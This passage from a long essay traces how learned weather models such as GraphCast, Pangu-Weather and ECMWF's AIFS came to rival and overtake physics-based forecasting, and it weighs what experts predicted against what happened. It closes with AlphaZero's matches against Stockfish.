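He gave the same reason for the last two forecasts. He noted that DeepMind chose problems with a clear score and plenty of representative data, and that small molecules lacked the data while the folding process lacked both. Companies kept much of the small-molecule data private, and the public data covered a narrow range. Some of this is now changing. OpenBind, a British project, aims to determine 500,000 structures of proteins with small molecules attached over five years, and drug companies have begun to let outside teams train models on their private archives.

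## Weather forecasting to 2021: why meteorologists doubted that a learned model could win

Hardly any protein specialist had written down a dated expectation before AlphaFold, but in 2020 and 2021 several meteorologists published detailed reasons for doubting that a learned model could match the physical ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose model other forecasters treat as the gold standard, published a ten-year plan for machine learning. Learned models began to outperform ECMWF's model within about three years.

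### How a physical forecast works

In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for calculating the weather by hand from the laws of physics. He imagined a great hall full of people, each working on one equation for one part of the map. Jule Charney and John von Neumann tried the idea on a computer in 1950, using one equation for one level of the atmosphere. Their 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, according to Durran, Weyn and colleagues (2021), in *Can Deep Learning Replace Current Numerical Weather Prediction Models?*

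Numerical weather prediction, as meteorologists call the modern method, has five steps, which Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021), in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, describe in detail:

1. Observation. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, radar and satellites supply millions of measurements a day. These still leave much of the atmosphere unmeasured.
2. Data assimilation. The model needs a starting value for every variable in every grid box. The centre takes its previous forecast for the present moment and adjusts it to fit the new measurements, allowing for the likely errors in both.
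3. Simulation. The model works out from the equations for air movement, mass and heat how each box will change over a short interval, then repeats this until it reaches the date of the forecast. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a box, so the model estimates their average effect with simplified formulas called parameterisations, which scientists tune by comparing results with observations.
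4. Ensembles. Small errors in the starting values grow until they spoil the forecast. The centre therefore runs the model many times from slightly different starting points. If 15 of 50 runs produce a storm, the chance of a storm is about 30%.
5. Post-processing. Statistical corrections remove known biases and adapt the output to particular places.

In 2020 ECMWF's main model had grid boxes about 10 km wide and 137 vertical levels. A ten-day forecast took about an hour on 11,664 processor cores.

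Forecasters usually judge such a model by how well it predicts the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about half its value at sea level. This height is around 5.5 km, and its highs and lows show where the large weather systems are. One score is the root-mean-square error, the typical gap between forecast and actual heights. The other is the anomaly correlation, which compares departures from the long-term average:

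anomaly correlation = Σ f′t′ / √(Σ f′² × Σ t′²)

Here f′ is the forecast height minus the average, t′ is the actual height minus the average, and the sums cover the whole map, weighting each point by the area it represents. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast whose pattern is unrelated to the actual pattern scores 0. ECMWF's forecasts stayed above 0.8 for about seven days.

Forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, according to a 2015 review in *Nature* by Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet. A six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. *Richardson's Forecast* (2022) counts the models behind these forecasts among the finest achievements of twentieth-century meteorology. Peter Dueben, ECMWF's coordinator for machine learning, asked on a slide in 2020 why it was hard for machine learning to compete,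 and answered, "Because our models are astonishing!"

### Learned models against coarse physical ones

Weather researchers have used machine learning for more than 25 years, according to de Burgh-Day and Leeuwenburg (2023), in *Machine learning for numerical weather and climate modelling*. It mostly played a supporting role. *Towards implementing artificial intelligence post-processing in weather and climate*, which grew out of a 2019 workshop in Oxford, describes neural networks that picked out likely hailstorms in the output of physical models.

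From 2018 a few researchers tried to replace the whole simulation step with a neural network. They trained it on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by running data assimilation over old observations. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, provided hourly global maps back to 1979. Data assimilation uses a physical model, so the learned models depended on decades of work on the physical ones.

Dueben and Bauer (2018), both at ECMWF, reported one of the first attempts to forecast weather with a learned model in *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*. Their network predicted the one-hour change in a map of 500 hPa heights with only 60 by 31 points, and they fed each result back in to produce a five-day forecast. In his slides, Dueben called its errors "comparable if we compare like with like". But Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) wrote in *WeatherBench* that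 the best version could not beat ECMWF's model running at a similarly coarse resolution.

In 2019 Jonathan Weyn, Dale Durran and Rich Caruana got better results, though against a weaker benchmark. Their network for the northern hemisphere was more accurate than the kind of single-equation model that Charney and von Neumann ran in 1950, and it was more accurate than the long-term average up to five days ahead.

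These groups used different data, regions and tests, so their results were hard to compare. WeatherBench, published in February 2020, gave everyone the same ERA5 data, test years (2017 and 2018) and scores. It also included runs of ECMWF's model at two coarse resolutions, T42 and T63, and described beating them as a realistic target. The table gives the errors in 500 hPa height, converted to metres.

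| Forecast | Type | Error at 3 days (m) | Error at 5 days (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's weather repeated | No model | 95 | 105 |
| Average for the time of year | No model | 83 | 83 |
| WeatherBench's simple network | Learned | 64 | 77 |
| ECMWF model, T42 (310 km) | Physical | 50 | 76 |
| Weyn and colleagues, 2020 | Learned | 38 | 62 |
| ECMWF model, T63 (210 km) | Physical | 27 | 47 |
| Rasp and Thuerey, best versions | Learned | 27 | 51 |
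| ECMWF model in service (10 km) | Physical | 16 | 34 |

Weyn's new network covered the globe and beat T42 easily. A few months later Rasp and Thuerey (2020), in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*, matched T63 at three days. They used a type of network developed for recognising images and, to give it more examples, trained it first on 150 years of simulated weather from a climate model and then on ERA5. At five days it was slightly less accurate than T63 on height but more accurate on temperature about 1.5 km up.

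The comparison favoured the learned models because ECMWF had never tuned its model to run at such coarse resolutions. It also did not show how blurred the learned models' forecasts were. Suppose a storm will lower the 500 hPa height by 100 m at one of two equally likely places. A forecaster who picks one place will be exactly right half the time and off by 100 m at both places the other half, which gives an expected total squared error of 10,000 m². Forecasting a 50 m dip at both places always gives 5,000 m². A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to predict a weakened storm at both places. Rasp and Thuerey's five-day rain forecasts contained no extreme events.

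The table also shows that the best learned model in August 2020 forecast three days ahead about as accurately as ECMWF forecast four and a quarter days ahead. That gap of a little over a day is equivalent to about twelve years of progress at the usual rate. But the best learned error at three days had fallen from 64 m to 27 m within about six months of the benchmark's publication. The fall exaggerates the pace, because the 64 m came from a deliberately simple network. Even so, it was the first strong sign that learned models could compete, and nobody seems to have extrapolated the trend. Each of Rasp and Thuerey's networks took about a day to train on one graphics card, a tiny fraction of the computing power used for AlphaGo.

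### Was there enough weather to learn from?

Rasp and Thuerey concluded that learned models were unlikely to close the gap to the best physical models, because there was not enough training data. Forty years of hourly weather maps provide about 350,000 examples, but the weather changes little from one hour to the next. Rasp and colleagues had estimated that only about 15,000 of these examples are independent, assuming a new weather situation arises once a day. Rasp and Thuerey also found that larger networks did better, but the gains levelled off and the networks increasingly fitted chance features of the training years. They took this as a sign that the amount of data limits how skilful a model can become.

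Tim Palmer, an Oxford physicist and longtime advocate of ensemble forecasting, made a stronger version of the argument in *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* (2020). He thought it "extremely unlikely" that AI would completely replace numerical prediction in the medium range, and did not believe AI would ever compete seriously seven to ten days ahead. He cited an estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two states of the northern hemisphere's atmosphere that agree to within observational error. He added that the features that decide a forecast a week ahead are often small and faint, so a network with limited data would miss them and learn the large, common patterns instead.

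The estimate of 10³⁰ years applies to a program that finds the most similar past day and copies what happened next. A neural network does not have to work like that. The weather over Paris six hours from now depends mostly on the air within some hundreds of kilometres, and the same physics holds over Tokyo. A network that uses the same small filters everywhere, as most of these did, can therefore learn from every part of every map. ERA5's full grid has over a million points. Neighbouring points are far from independent, but there are still many more than 15,000 useful examples. Dueben made this point in 2020, but only about rain forecasts for the next few hours. It applies equally to a ten-day forecast made in six-hour steps, as long as errors do not build up too quickly.

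The prediction drawn from the data argument was wrong. Models trained on reanalysis data later matched or beat the physical ones on single forecasts, as *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* acknowledges. By 2023 Rasp had moved to Google and was the corresponding author of *WeatherBench 2* (2023), which compares learned and physical models on the scores that forecasting centres use.

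Palmer's remark about complete replacement is harder to judge. Weather centres still run physical models, so he may be right that they won't be retired by 2030, the year his essay was about. He was wrong to doubt that learned models would compete seriously at seven to ten days. Learned models first won on single forecasts, though, which he wanted centres to stop issuing by 2030 because they imply a certainty that nobody has.

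Rasp and Thuerey also correctly noted that even a learned model as good as the physical ones would need a starting state from data assimilation, which relies on a physical model. The first learned models to overtake ECMWF's still got their starting states that way.

### "A number of fundamental breakthroughs"

Schultz and colleagues at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany asked the harder question of whether one learned system could replace data assimilation, simulation and post-processing together, going straight from observations to finished forecasts. They wrote that physical models might one day become obsolete but that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first. That conclusion was much more reasonable for the whole chain than for the simulation step alone, where learned models went on to beat physical ones with kinds of network that already existed.

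These skeptics were not hostile to machine learning. They complained that researchers had used the failure of simple networks to discredit much more powerful ones. They also warned that some studies had made networks look too good by assigning hours of weather at random to training and testing, which put near-copies of the training data in the test. They proposed keeping whole blocks of time separate.

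Their other main doubts have fared differently:

- Physical consistency. A network may learn patterns that break the laws of physics. Rasp and Thuerey found an example in their own model, where the three-day forecast for London sometimes depended on conditions as far away as Hawaii, although a disturbance takes five or six days just to cross the Atlantic. Schultz and colleagues thought a learned system would probably succeed only with some physical knowledge built in. They were wrong about this for forecasts of up to ten days. They admitted that physical models are not perfectly consistent either, since some do not exactly conserve mass or energy. The concern was justified for longer simulations, where the early learned models were not stable enough, and for climates very different from those in the training data.
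- Extremes. At any one place in Germany, rain heavier than 25 mm an hour occurs fewer than ten times in a decade, which gives a network little to learn from. This concern has held up best, at least for rain. *Deep learning techniques for extreme rainfall prediction*, a recent review, describes networks that correct the output of physical models as a prominent strategy for operational rainfall forecasts. But the physical models were no paragon here. Palmer recalled a speaker who was proud that ECMWF had given a 30% chance of unusually heavy rain a week before the 2018 floods in Kerala. An Indian scientist replied that nobody there would have noticed rain of that size, and that the real event had been far more extreme.
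- Uncertainty. A forecast needs honest probabilities, and learned models were far behind ECMWF's ensembles. WeatherBench itself tested only single forecasts, although virtually every operational centre ran ensembles, as *WeatherBench Probability* (2022) pointed out. This was a real weakness of the first models that overtook ECMWF's on single forecasts, but it did not last. NeuralGCM, a hybrid of a physical solver and learned components, competed with ECMWF's ensemble at ranges of one to fifteen days.

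### ECMWF's plan for 2021 to 2031

In January 2021 ECMWF published a roadmap for machine learning over the next ten years. Dueben, its lead author, and Bauer, a co-author, had built one of the first learned global models, and through the roadmap they helped decide how seriously ECMWF would take learned models. The roadmap was a plan rather than a prediction, but it shows where ECMWF, the leading incumbent, expected machine learning to be useful.

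| Date | What ECMWF aimed for |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Learned tools that process observations and correct the physical model's biases during data assimilation |
| 2023 | Fast learned copies of the formulas for radiation and for the drag from atmospheric waves; at least five learned applications in daily service |
| 2024 | Machine learning among the tests for choosing a new supercomputer |
| 2025 | Chips designed for machine learning speeding up at least two parts of the physical model |
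| 2031 | Machine learning "fully integrated" into weather prediction and climate services |

ECMWF planned for neural networks to assist the physical model, imitate its slowest parts or correct its mistakes. None of its dated milestones includes a learned model that makes the whole forecast. That idea appears in one of the 25 rows of an appendix on current projects, where the next step is to explore irregular grids with a Swiss university. ECMWF set no scientific milestones because it did not think it "credible to quantify breakthroughs".

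ECMWF planned to keep neural networks in a supporting role, as Koehn's translation group had in 2016. This was sensible for a public service that had to deliver forecasts every day, and its vision for 2031 is broad enough to cover almost any outcome. But ECMWF badly misjudged the pace of change, as it later acknowledged. By 2025 it was running its own learned forecast model in regular service.

### The more hopeful forecasts

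Dueben was less certain than the roadmap suggests. In his 2020 talks he showed a scale of what machine learning might mean for weather prediction in ten years, from "no long-term effect" to replacing conventional models, and said the range of uncertainty was still very large. On a slide in *Machine learning for weather and climate predictions*, he answered "Unlikely…" to the question of whether a fully learned model was the future. His reasons included unstable simulations and only about 40 years of data, though he also noted a lot of progress at the time. A wide range was the right answer in 2020, but he gave no probabilities, so his forecast can't be given a Brier score.

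Durran was the most optimistic of the specialists. In October 2021 he said that learned models had the potential to "revolutionize weather forecasting", as the first computer forecasts had done in the 1950s. His argument was mainly about speed. His group's model described the atmosphere with six maps, compared with 819 layers of data in ECMWF's ensemble, and made a one-week forecast in a tenth of a second on one GPU. The group could therefore run 320 forecasts where ECMWF ran 50, and expected the larger number to give better estimates of rare events. The model was also evidence that a forecasting model didn't need built-in physics. It was trained without physical constraints, yet it could run freely for months and produce realistic-looking weather maps.

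The accuracy of Durran's deep learning ensemble was less impressive. On a chart of forecasts up to two weeks ahead, he marked a gap of three days, apparently how far it trailed ECMWF's ensemble. By April 2022, *Toward Replacing Current NWP with Deep Learning Weather Prediction* (Durran, Weyn and colleagues, 2022) reported that it matched ECMWF's ensemble only from the fourth week of the forecast on, judged by temperature at a height of about 1.5 km and a score that in effect adds up Brier scores over every possible temperature threshold.

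A sceptic could answer that all forecasts a month ahead are poor. Palmer had made a similar argument about seasonal forecasts, where AI was already becoming competitive. He thought competing there was easy because the physical models had such large errors, and that the remedy was to improve those models. Durran gave no date for the revolution, but he suggested that learned models might be particularly suited to forecasts several weeks ahead. Their first clear wins instead came within the first ten days, where the physical models were strongest.

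## Weather forecasting, 2022 to 2026: learned models overtake physics-based ones on most measures

At the start of 2022, learned weather models were still well behind ECMWF's physics-based model. By the end of the year, Huawei and Google DeepMind had each reported a learned model that beat it, and in 2025 ECMWF put its own learned models into regular service.

### Four models in one year

Ryan Keisler had no institutional affiliation when he published *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* in February 2022. His graph neural network covered the globe with points one degree apart, about 110 km at the equator, and predicted the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. This type of network stores a list of numbers at each point and repeatedly updates it from the lists at connected points. It suits a globe better than a network built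 for flat images does, because the cells of a latitude–longitude map shrink towards the poles.

Keisler found his network about as accurate as ECMWF's model and the American Global Forecast System (GFS) when he scored all three on a one-degree grid and started the network from reanalysis data. Both conditions favored his network, because a coarse grid hides the fine detail that a 10 km model can supply, and a reanalysis uses observations that arrive too late for a real forecast. He also wrote that such a system could in principle outperform the physical ones by learning effects that their equations leave out or represent badly, and a learned system did outperform them nine months later.

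A week after Keisler's paper, a team led by the chipmaker NVIDIA presented *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022), the first network to train on ERA5's full quarter-degree grid, with points about 28 km apart. It did part of its arithmetic on waves of different lengths instead of on individual points, so distant regions could influence each other with little computation. In a follow-up, also called *FourCastNet*, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) reported that the network produced forecasts at 80,000 times the speed of a physical model, but they described its accuracy only as "approaching" the best.

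Huawei's Pangu-Weather followed in November. It used several networks, each forecasting a different interval ahead, from one hour to 24. A five-day forecast could take five 24-hour steps instead of 20 six-hour ones, so errors had fewer steps over which to build up. According to ECMWF's 2025 history, *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, Pangu-Weather was the first learned model whose makers claimed to beat ECMWF's model on most variables. They also reported much better tracks for tropical cyclones.

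Google DeepMind published its own model on Christmas Eve. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a graph network like Keisler's, but on the quarter-degree grid and with connections of several lengths, so that information can cross an ocean in a few updates. The team compared it with the best physical single forecast on 1,380 targets, each a particular variable at a particular height and forecast range, and it was significantly better on 90% of them. (ECMWF's history gives a figure of over 99%, presumably for a narrower set of targets.)

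There were good reasons to doubt these results. The developers came from outside meteorology, started their test forecasts from reanalysis data, and trained their models to minimise squared error, which rewards blurred forecasts. In early 2023 ECMWF became the first centre to run the models in real time from its own operational starting conditions. It found that the reanalysis data and the blurring had inflated the scores but did not account for all of the gains. ECMWF had more to lose than anyone from this finding, so it is strong evidence. Learned models therefore overtook physics-based ones on single forecasts in November 2022.

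The networks used designs that already existed in other fields, and they were trained on the same ERA5 maps that Rasp and Thuerey had thought too few. The scale, however, was much larger. Dueben and Bauer's network of 2018 forecast one map, while GraphCast's input had six variables at 37 heights plus five at single levels, or 227 maps. Kurth and colleagues trained FourCastNet in 67 minutes on 3,072 GPUs, or about 3,450 GPU-hours, whereas each of Rasp and Thuerey's networks had needed about 24. Sceptics had therefore drawn their conclusions about the limits of the data from networks trained with less than a hundredth of the GPU time. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Advances and prospects of deep learning for medium-range extreme weather forecasting*, give much of the credit to the technology companies, which brought both the hardware and the specialists.

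### One learned forecast, step by step

ECMWF's own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), builds on Keisler's network and GraphCast. Its basic version, AIFS Single, produces one forecast at a time. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, describe how it works:

1. Input. The program receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago. This includes temperature, wind, humidity and the height of each pressure surface at 13 levels, and surface values such as air pressure and soil moisture. It also receives facts that the network does not have to forecast, such as the terrain and the time of day.
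2. Encoding. One part of the network condenses the quarter-degree grid onto 40,320 points about one degree apart.
3. Processing. Sixteen layers of attention, the mechanism that the translation networks used, update each point from the points around it.
4. Decoding. The last part returns to the fine grid and gives the weather six hours from now.
5. Repetition. The program treats this forecast as the new present and starts again. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on one GPU.

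ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), advances in nine-minute steps, so it needs 1,600 of them for the same ten days. It cannot take six-hour steps because the usual methods of solving the equations become unstable at that length.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a weighted squared error:

loss = average of s × w × (forecast − actual)²

The average covers all grid points, levels and variables, with the variables rescaled to comparable units. The weight w is p/1000 or 0.2, whichever is larger, where p is the pressure in hectopascals. An error near the ground, at 1000 hPa, therefore counts twice as much as the same error at 500 hPa. The weight s depends on the variable. The preprint *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) gives it as 12 for the height of a pressure surface, 6 for temperature and 0.025 for rain. The developers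 chose these values by experiment, so even this learned model contains a fair amount of engineering.

Training has two phases and takes about three days on a European supercomputer. In the first, the network learns to forecast single six-hour steps from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022. In the second, it is trained on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022, which are the starting conditions for ECMWF's real forecasts. It makes a chain of forecasts, each starting from the output of the last, and the chain grows from one step to twelve. Training reduces the error along the whole chain, so the network also learns from the slightly wrong inputs that it produces itself.

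Moldovan and colleagues tested what had improved the model since its previous version. For the upper air, the improvement came mostly from more training data, chiefly from extending the second training phase from two years of analyses to seven. The sceptics of 2020 were thus right that data limited the skill of learned models, but the learned models surpassed the physics-based ones despite that limit.

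The main gain in rain forecasts came from a little built-in physics. The previous version sometimes forecast negative rain, or more convective rain than total rain. The new one cuts off negative values and calculates convective rain as a fraction of the total, which improved its rain forecasts by up to 12%. It still has no rule that makes it conserve mass or energy.

### ECMWF changes its mind

ECMWF counts a 2018 paper by its researchers Dueben and Bauer as the first on replacing a whole medium-range forecast model with a learned one, and its staff also helped to build WeatherBench. Yet ECMWF now admits that until 2022 it and other centres treated such models as a "scientific playground" and not as a serious alternative for daily forecasts. The 2021 roadmap, which gave machine learning a supporting role, dates from that period.

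ECMWF's plans changed within about a year. In the summer of 2023, with its member states' backing, it began a four-year machine learning project. The roadmap had focused on adding learned components to the physical model, but this was now one of three strands, alongside fully learned forecasting from reanalysis data and forecasting directly from observations. A first version of AIFS was running four times a day by October 2023. ECMWF reported that in December 2024 its governing council approved a strategy for 2025 to 2034 that made putting AIFS into service a priority. The previous strategy had planned only to combine machine learning with the physical methods.

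| Date | Centre | Learned system entering service |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | ECMWF | AIFS Single, one forecast at a time |
| 1 July 2025 | ECMWF | AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 forecasts |
| December 2025 | NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency | AIGFS (single forecast), AIGEFS (ensemble of 31) and HGEFS (learned and physical ensembles combined) |
| 12 May 2026 | ECMWF | Version 2 of both AIFS models, with waves and snow cover added |

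ECMWF adopted its learned model, AIFS, 27 months after the Pangu-Weather paper. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15% lower than the physical model's. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra range. ECMWF (2026) announced that the wave forecasts of AIFS version 2 also beat the physical model's by a substantial margin.

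NOAA developed AIGFS by further training GraphCast, a model built outside the agency, on NOAA's own analyses. A 16-day AIGFS forecast uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based GFS, according to the agency's release, which WeatherNation published as *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The German and Canadian weather services now also provide real-time forecasts from learned models.

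### From one forecast to fifty

Learned models could overtake physics-based ones more easily on single forecasts than on probabilistic ones. The sceptics of 2021 had pointed out that forecasters need probabilities, and a model trained to minimise squared error gives only one blurred forecast.

Google DeepMind introduced GenCast in December 2024. It uses diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does, so each run gives a different forecast. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, describe GenCast as comparable in skill to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

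ECMWF tried diffusion for its own ensemble but got better results, at lower cost, by changing what it trained the network to minimise. It used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less, and H(z) is 1 if the actual value was z or less and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

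Suppose again that a storm will lower the pressure surface by 100 m at one of two equally likely places. If an ensemble puts the storm at each place in half of its runs, it gives a 50% chance at either place for every threshold between 0 and 100 m. The Brier score at each threshold is 0.25, so the CRPS is 0.25 × 100 = 25 m. If every run instead shows a 50 m dip at both places, the ensemble gives the wrong outcome a 100% chance over a 50 m range of thresholds, and the CRPS is 50 m. Training on the CRPS therefore favors a set of sharp, differing forecasts over the blurred one that training on squared error favors.

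When its learned ensemble entered service, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models. The ensemble runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

NOAA is slightly inconsistent about its learned ensemble, AIGEFS. In the same release, it reports an extra 18 to 24 hours of skill and calls the ensemble's skill "comparable" to that of the physical one. The agency is clearer about HGEFS, which pools the 31 learned forecasts with 31 physical ones and consistently beats either set alone. Some of that advantage probably comes from having twice as many forecasts, but the learned and physical models also make different mistakes, which is a reason to keep both.

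### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

Hurricane forecasts are a good public test because the US National Hurricane Center scores every model and its own forecasters on the same storms each season. The table gives average errors in storm position for 2025, converted to kilometres, from the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecast | Atlantic, 3 days (km) | Atlantic, 5 days (km) | Eastern Pacific, 3 days (km) | Eastern Pacific, 5 days (km) |
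|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (learned) | 123 | 321 | 84 | 162 |
| Hurricane Center's official forecast | 151 | 312 | 97 | 207 |
| ECMWF physical model | 190 | 323 | 131 | 252 |
| GFS physical model | 238 | 671 | 145 | 295 |

DeepMind's model beat the forecasters at three days in both oceans, even though the forecasters had been using learned models since late June. Its entry is the average of an ensemble, and averaging lowers position errors, but this explains little of the lead because the average of the American physical ensemble was still 186 km off at three days in the Atlantic. The five-day figures are less reliable because they rest on 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, many for the same few storms. The comparison leaves out the season's first storms, for which DeepMind's forecasts were missing.

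Storm strength was harder to forecast. In the Atlantic, DeepMind and the official forecasters both had an average error of 14.6 knots (27 km/h) at three days. The European physical model's error was 29.6 knots, barely better than the 31.0 knots of a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and historical averages. ECMWF's learned model had no skill at forecasting strength either, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), although it tracked storms better than the physical one. In the eastern Pacific, physical models built specially for hurricanes forecast strength more accurately than DeepMind beyond two days.

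DeepMind's model kept its lead in predicting storms' paths in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported that up to 6 September it had been more accurate than any other publicly available model and the official forecast, by up to 30% at five days. A DeepMind paper in *Nature* in August found that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

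In October Hurricane Isaias hit Florida. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), Lowry describes an analysis by the company HurriLab that ranked DeepMind's models first, the learned ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA second and the physical ensembles a distant third. The physical ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, while DeepMind's models predicted the time to within a few hours three days before landfall. This is only one storm, and HurriLab's founder previously led the Hurricane Center's adoption of AI models, so he is not a neutral judge. But the result fits the rest of the season.

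The Hurricane Center used 2025 mainly for testing, and in 2026 added DeepMind's model to some of the weighted averages its forecasters rely on. Dan Brown, its head of forecasting operations, said in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. He thinks specialists now matter more than ever, because they examine aircraft and satellite data to see what a storm is doing and decide which models to believe.

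### Where the physical models still win

Kocsis and Baran compared wind speed forecasts from ECMWF's two ensembles at 9,246 weather stations around the world from July to November 2025. The forecasts were for wind 10 metres above the ground, which matters for wind farms and storm warnings. The physical ensemble's raw forecasts were substantially better at every range from one to fifteen days ahead.

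This seems to contradict ECMWF's technical advisory committee, which noted in October 2025 that AIFS was ahead on the same kind of wind, especially over Europe. The committee also found that AIFS's advantage was larger over flat ground, which suggests that grid spacing explains the difference. AIFS has grid points about 31 km apart and the physical model about 9 km, and each station was compared with its nearest grid point. In mountains or on a coast, a 31 km grid smooths away much of what makes the local wind different. When Kocsis and Baran statistically corrected both forecasts using past measurements, most of the gap disappeared, and the physical ensemble stayed ahead mostly at short range. A user who applies such corrections loses little by choosing AIFS, but the physical model is the better choice for raw wind forecasts at a station.

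A weather map is a sum of waves of different lengths, and blurring also leaves too little energy in the short ones. Models trained on squared error blur their forecasts more as the range grows. NOAA trained AIGFS partly on a loss that compares maps wave by wave. NOAA's *Change Log* reports that AIGFS's forecasts of hurricane strength are now comparable to those of the GFS, though the agency's release that month still listed them as worse.

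Learned models forecast rare extremes less well because of the blurring and because they have few examples to train on. Olivetti and Messori observed in 2024 that many developers published little or no testing on extremes, and that Pangu-Weather did not forecast rain at all. The pre-operational AIFS predicted too much drizzle and too little rain above 10 mm a day. Learned models also tend to make tropical cyclones too weak, although DeepMind's recent results show that this can be avoided. They are not weak on all extremes, since AIFS makes fewer large temperature errors than the physical model, particularly on still winter days.

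Learned models are also limited in climates unlike the present. ECMWF notes that a network trained only on recent decades learns to reproduce the recent climate, and that it is unclear how a learned model would handle the effects of a big volcanic eruption.

### Why nobody has switched the physical models off

AIFS depends on the IFS for both training and forecasting. Its main training data, ERA5, come from a 2016 version of the physical model, and according to ECMWF, training for AIFS ENS version 2 used no observations. AIFS forecasts also start from the physical model's analysis of the present weather, so AIFS would have no starting point if ECMWF shut down the whole physical system.

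The dependence became visible in 2026, when ECMWF prepared a major upgrade of the IFS known as Cycle 50r1. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports tests over two months in which several learned models were started from the new version's analyses. The upgrade improved the physical model's forecasts and hardly affected those of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, but GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and AIFS version 1.1 got worse. Developers had given the last three a final round of training on recent ECMWF analyses, which improves forecasts but ties a model to the quirks of the system that produced those analyses. ECMWF retrained AIFS with data from the new cycle before launching version 2.

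ECMWF chose to stop running the outside models altogether. These four learned models were the first systems discussed here that it retired, after about three years, because newer learned models had made them obsolete.

The physical model also provides finer detail and many more variables than AIFS, and it represents the links between air, ocean and sea ice, which AIFS cannot do. ECMWF still calls it "indispensable" for these purposes in *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. It is still improving. An upgrade in November 2024 brought the largest single gain in its ensemble's upper-air scores since 2011, and ECMWF planned two more upgrades for 2026.

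ECMWF expects learned models to become the default for most uses, with physics-based models kept as a backup for unprecedented events and a source of training data. It thinks the physics-based models are unlikely to disappear "in the foreseeable future", a prediction too vague to score.

### Forecasting straight from observations

Physics-based models are still needed only for data assimilation. Schultz and colleagues thought that replacing the whole forecasting chain would take fundamental breakthroughs, and they have not yet been proved wrong.

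Several groups are trying to forecast the weather without a physical model. Some of their systems train on the ERA5 reanalysis but need no reanalysis or physical model to make a forecast. ECMWF's prototype, GraphDOP, leaves out reanalysis even in training. It learns to predict future measurements from current ones, so it never needs a physical model's estimate of the state of the atmosphere.

GraphDOP makes usable forecasts and keeps improving, but it was still less accurate than the IFS in 2025. ECMWF compared it with Keisler's network, which had shown promise before learned models led the field, but said machine learning might equally prove unable to surpass physical data assimilation. It still thinks a fully learned chain, from measurements to finished forecasts, will probably exist one day, but gave no date.

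## Fields where the engineered system held its ground or absorbed the learned one

Weather centres kept their physical models because the learned ones still need them. Chess engines survived by adopting their challenger's best idea. Learned models had not really beaten fluid simulators in most of the comparisons where researchers reported a win. People who know only the famous victories will expect learned models to win more often and sooner than they do.

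### Chess engines

Twenty years after Deep Blue, the best chess engines still used its approach. Stockfish, a free, volunteer-maintained program, scored positions with features that experts had chosen by hand, such as king safety, and searched about 70 million positions a second. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), many specialists believed that its method, alpha-beta search, was inherently better for chess than the Monte Carlo tree search that AlphaGo used.

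DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Its search was similar to AlphaGo's and examined only 80,000 positions a second. In 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

Many chess enthusiasts objected to the match conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, sent a list of complaints that Doggers published in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Romstad complained that each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its methods for spending extra time on critical moves. He also said that the version was a year old, had not been tested much with so many parallel threads, and had far too little memory for storing positions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had no book of opening moves, but according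 to *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* he did not think a fairer match would have changed the winner.

A rematch met most of these objections. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, gave each side three hours plus 15 seconds a move and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in its championship matches. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, noted that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and lost only when it had a thirtieth. Romstad had rightly expected far more draws under normal conditions. The share rose from 72% to 84%.

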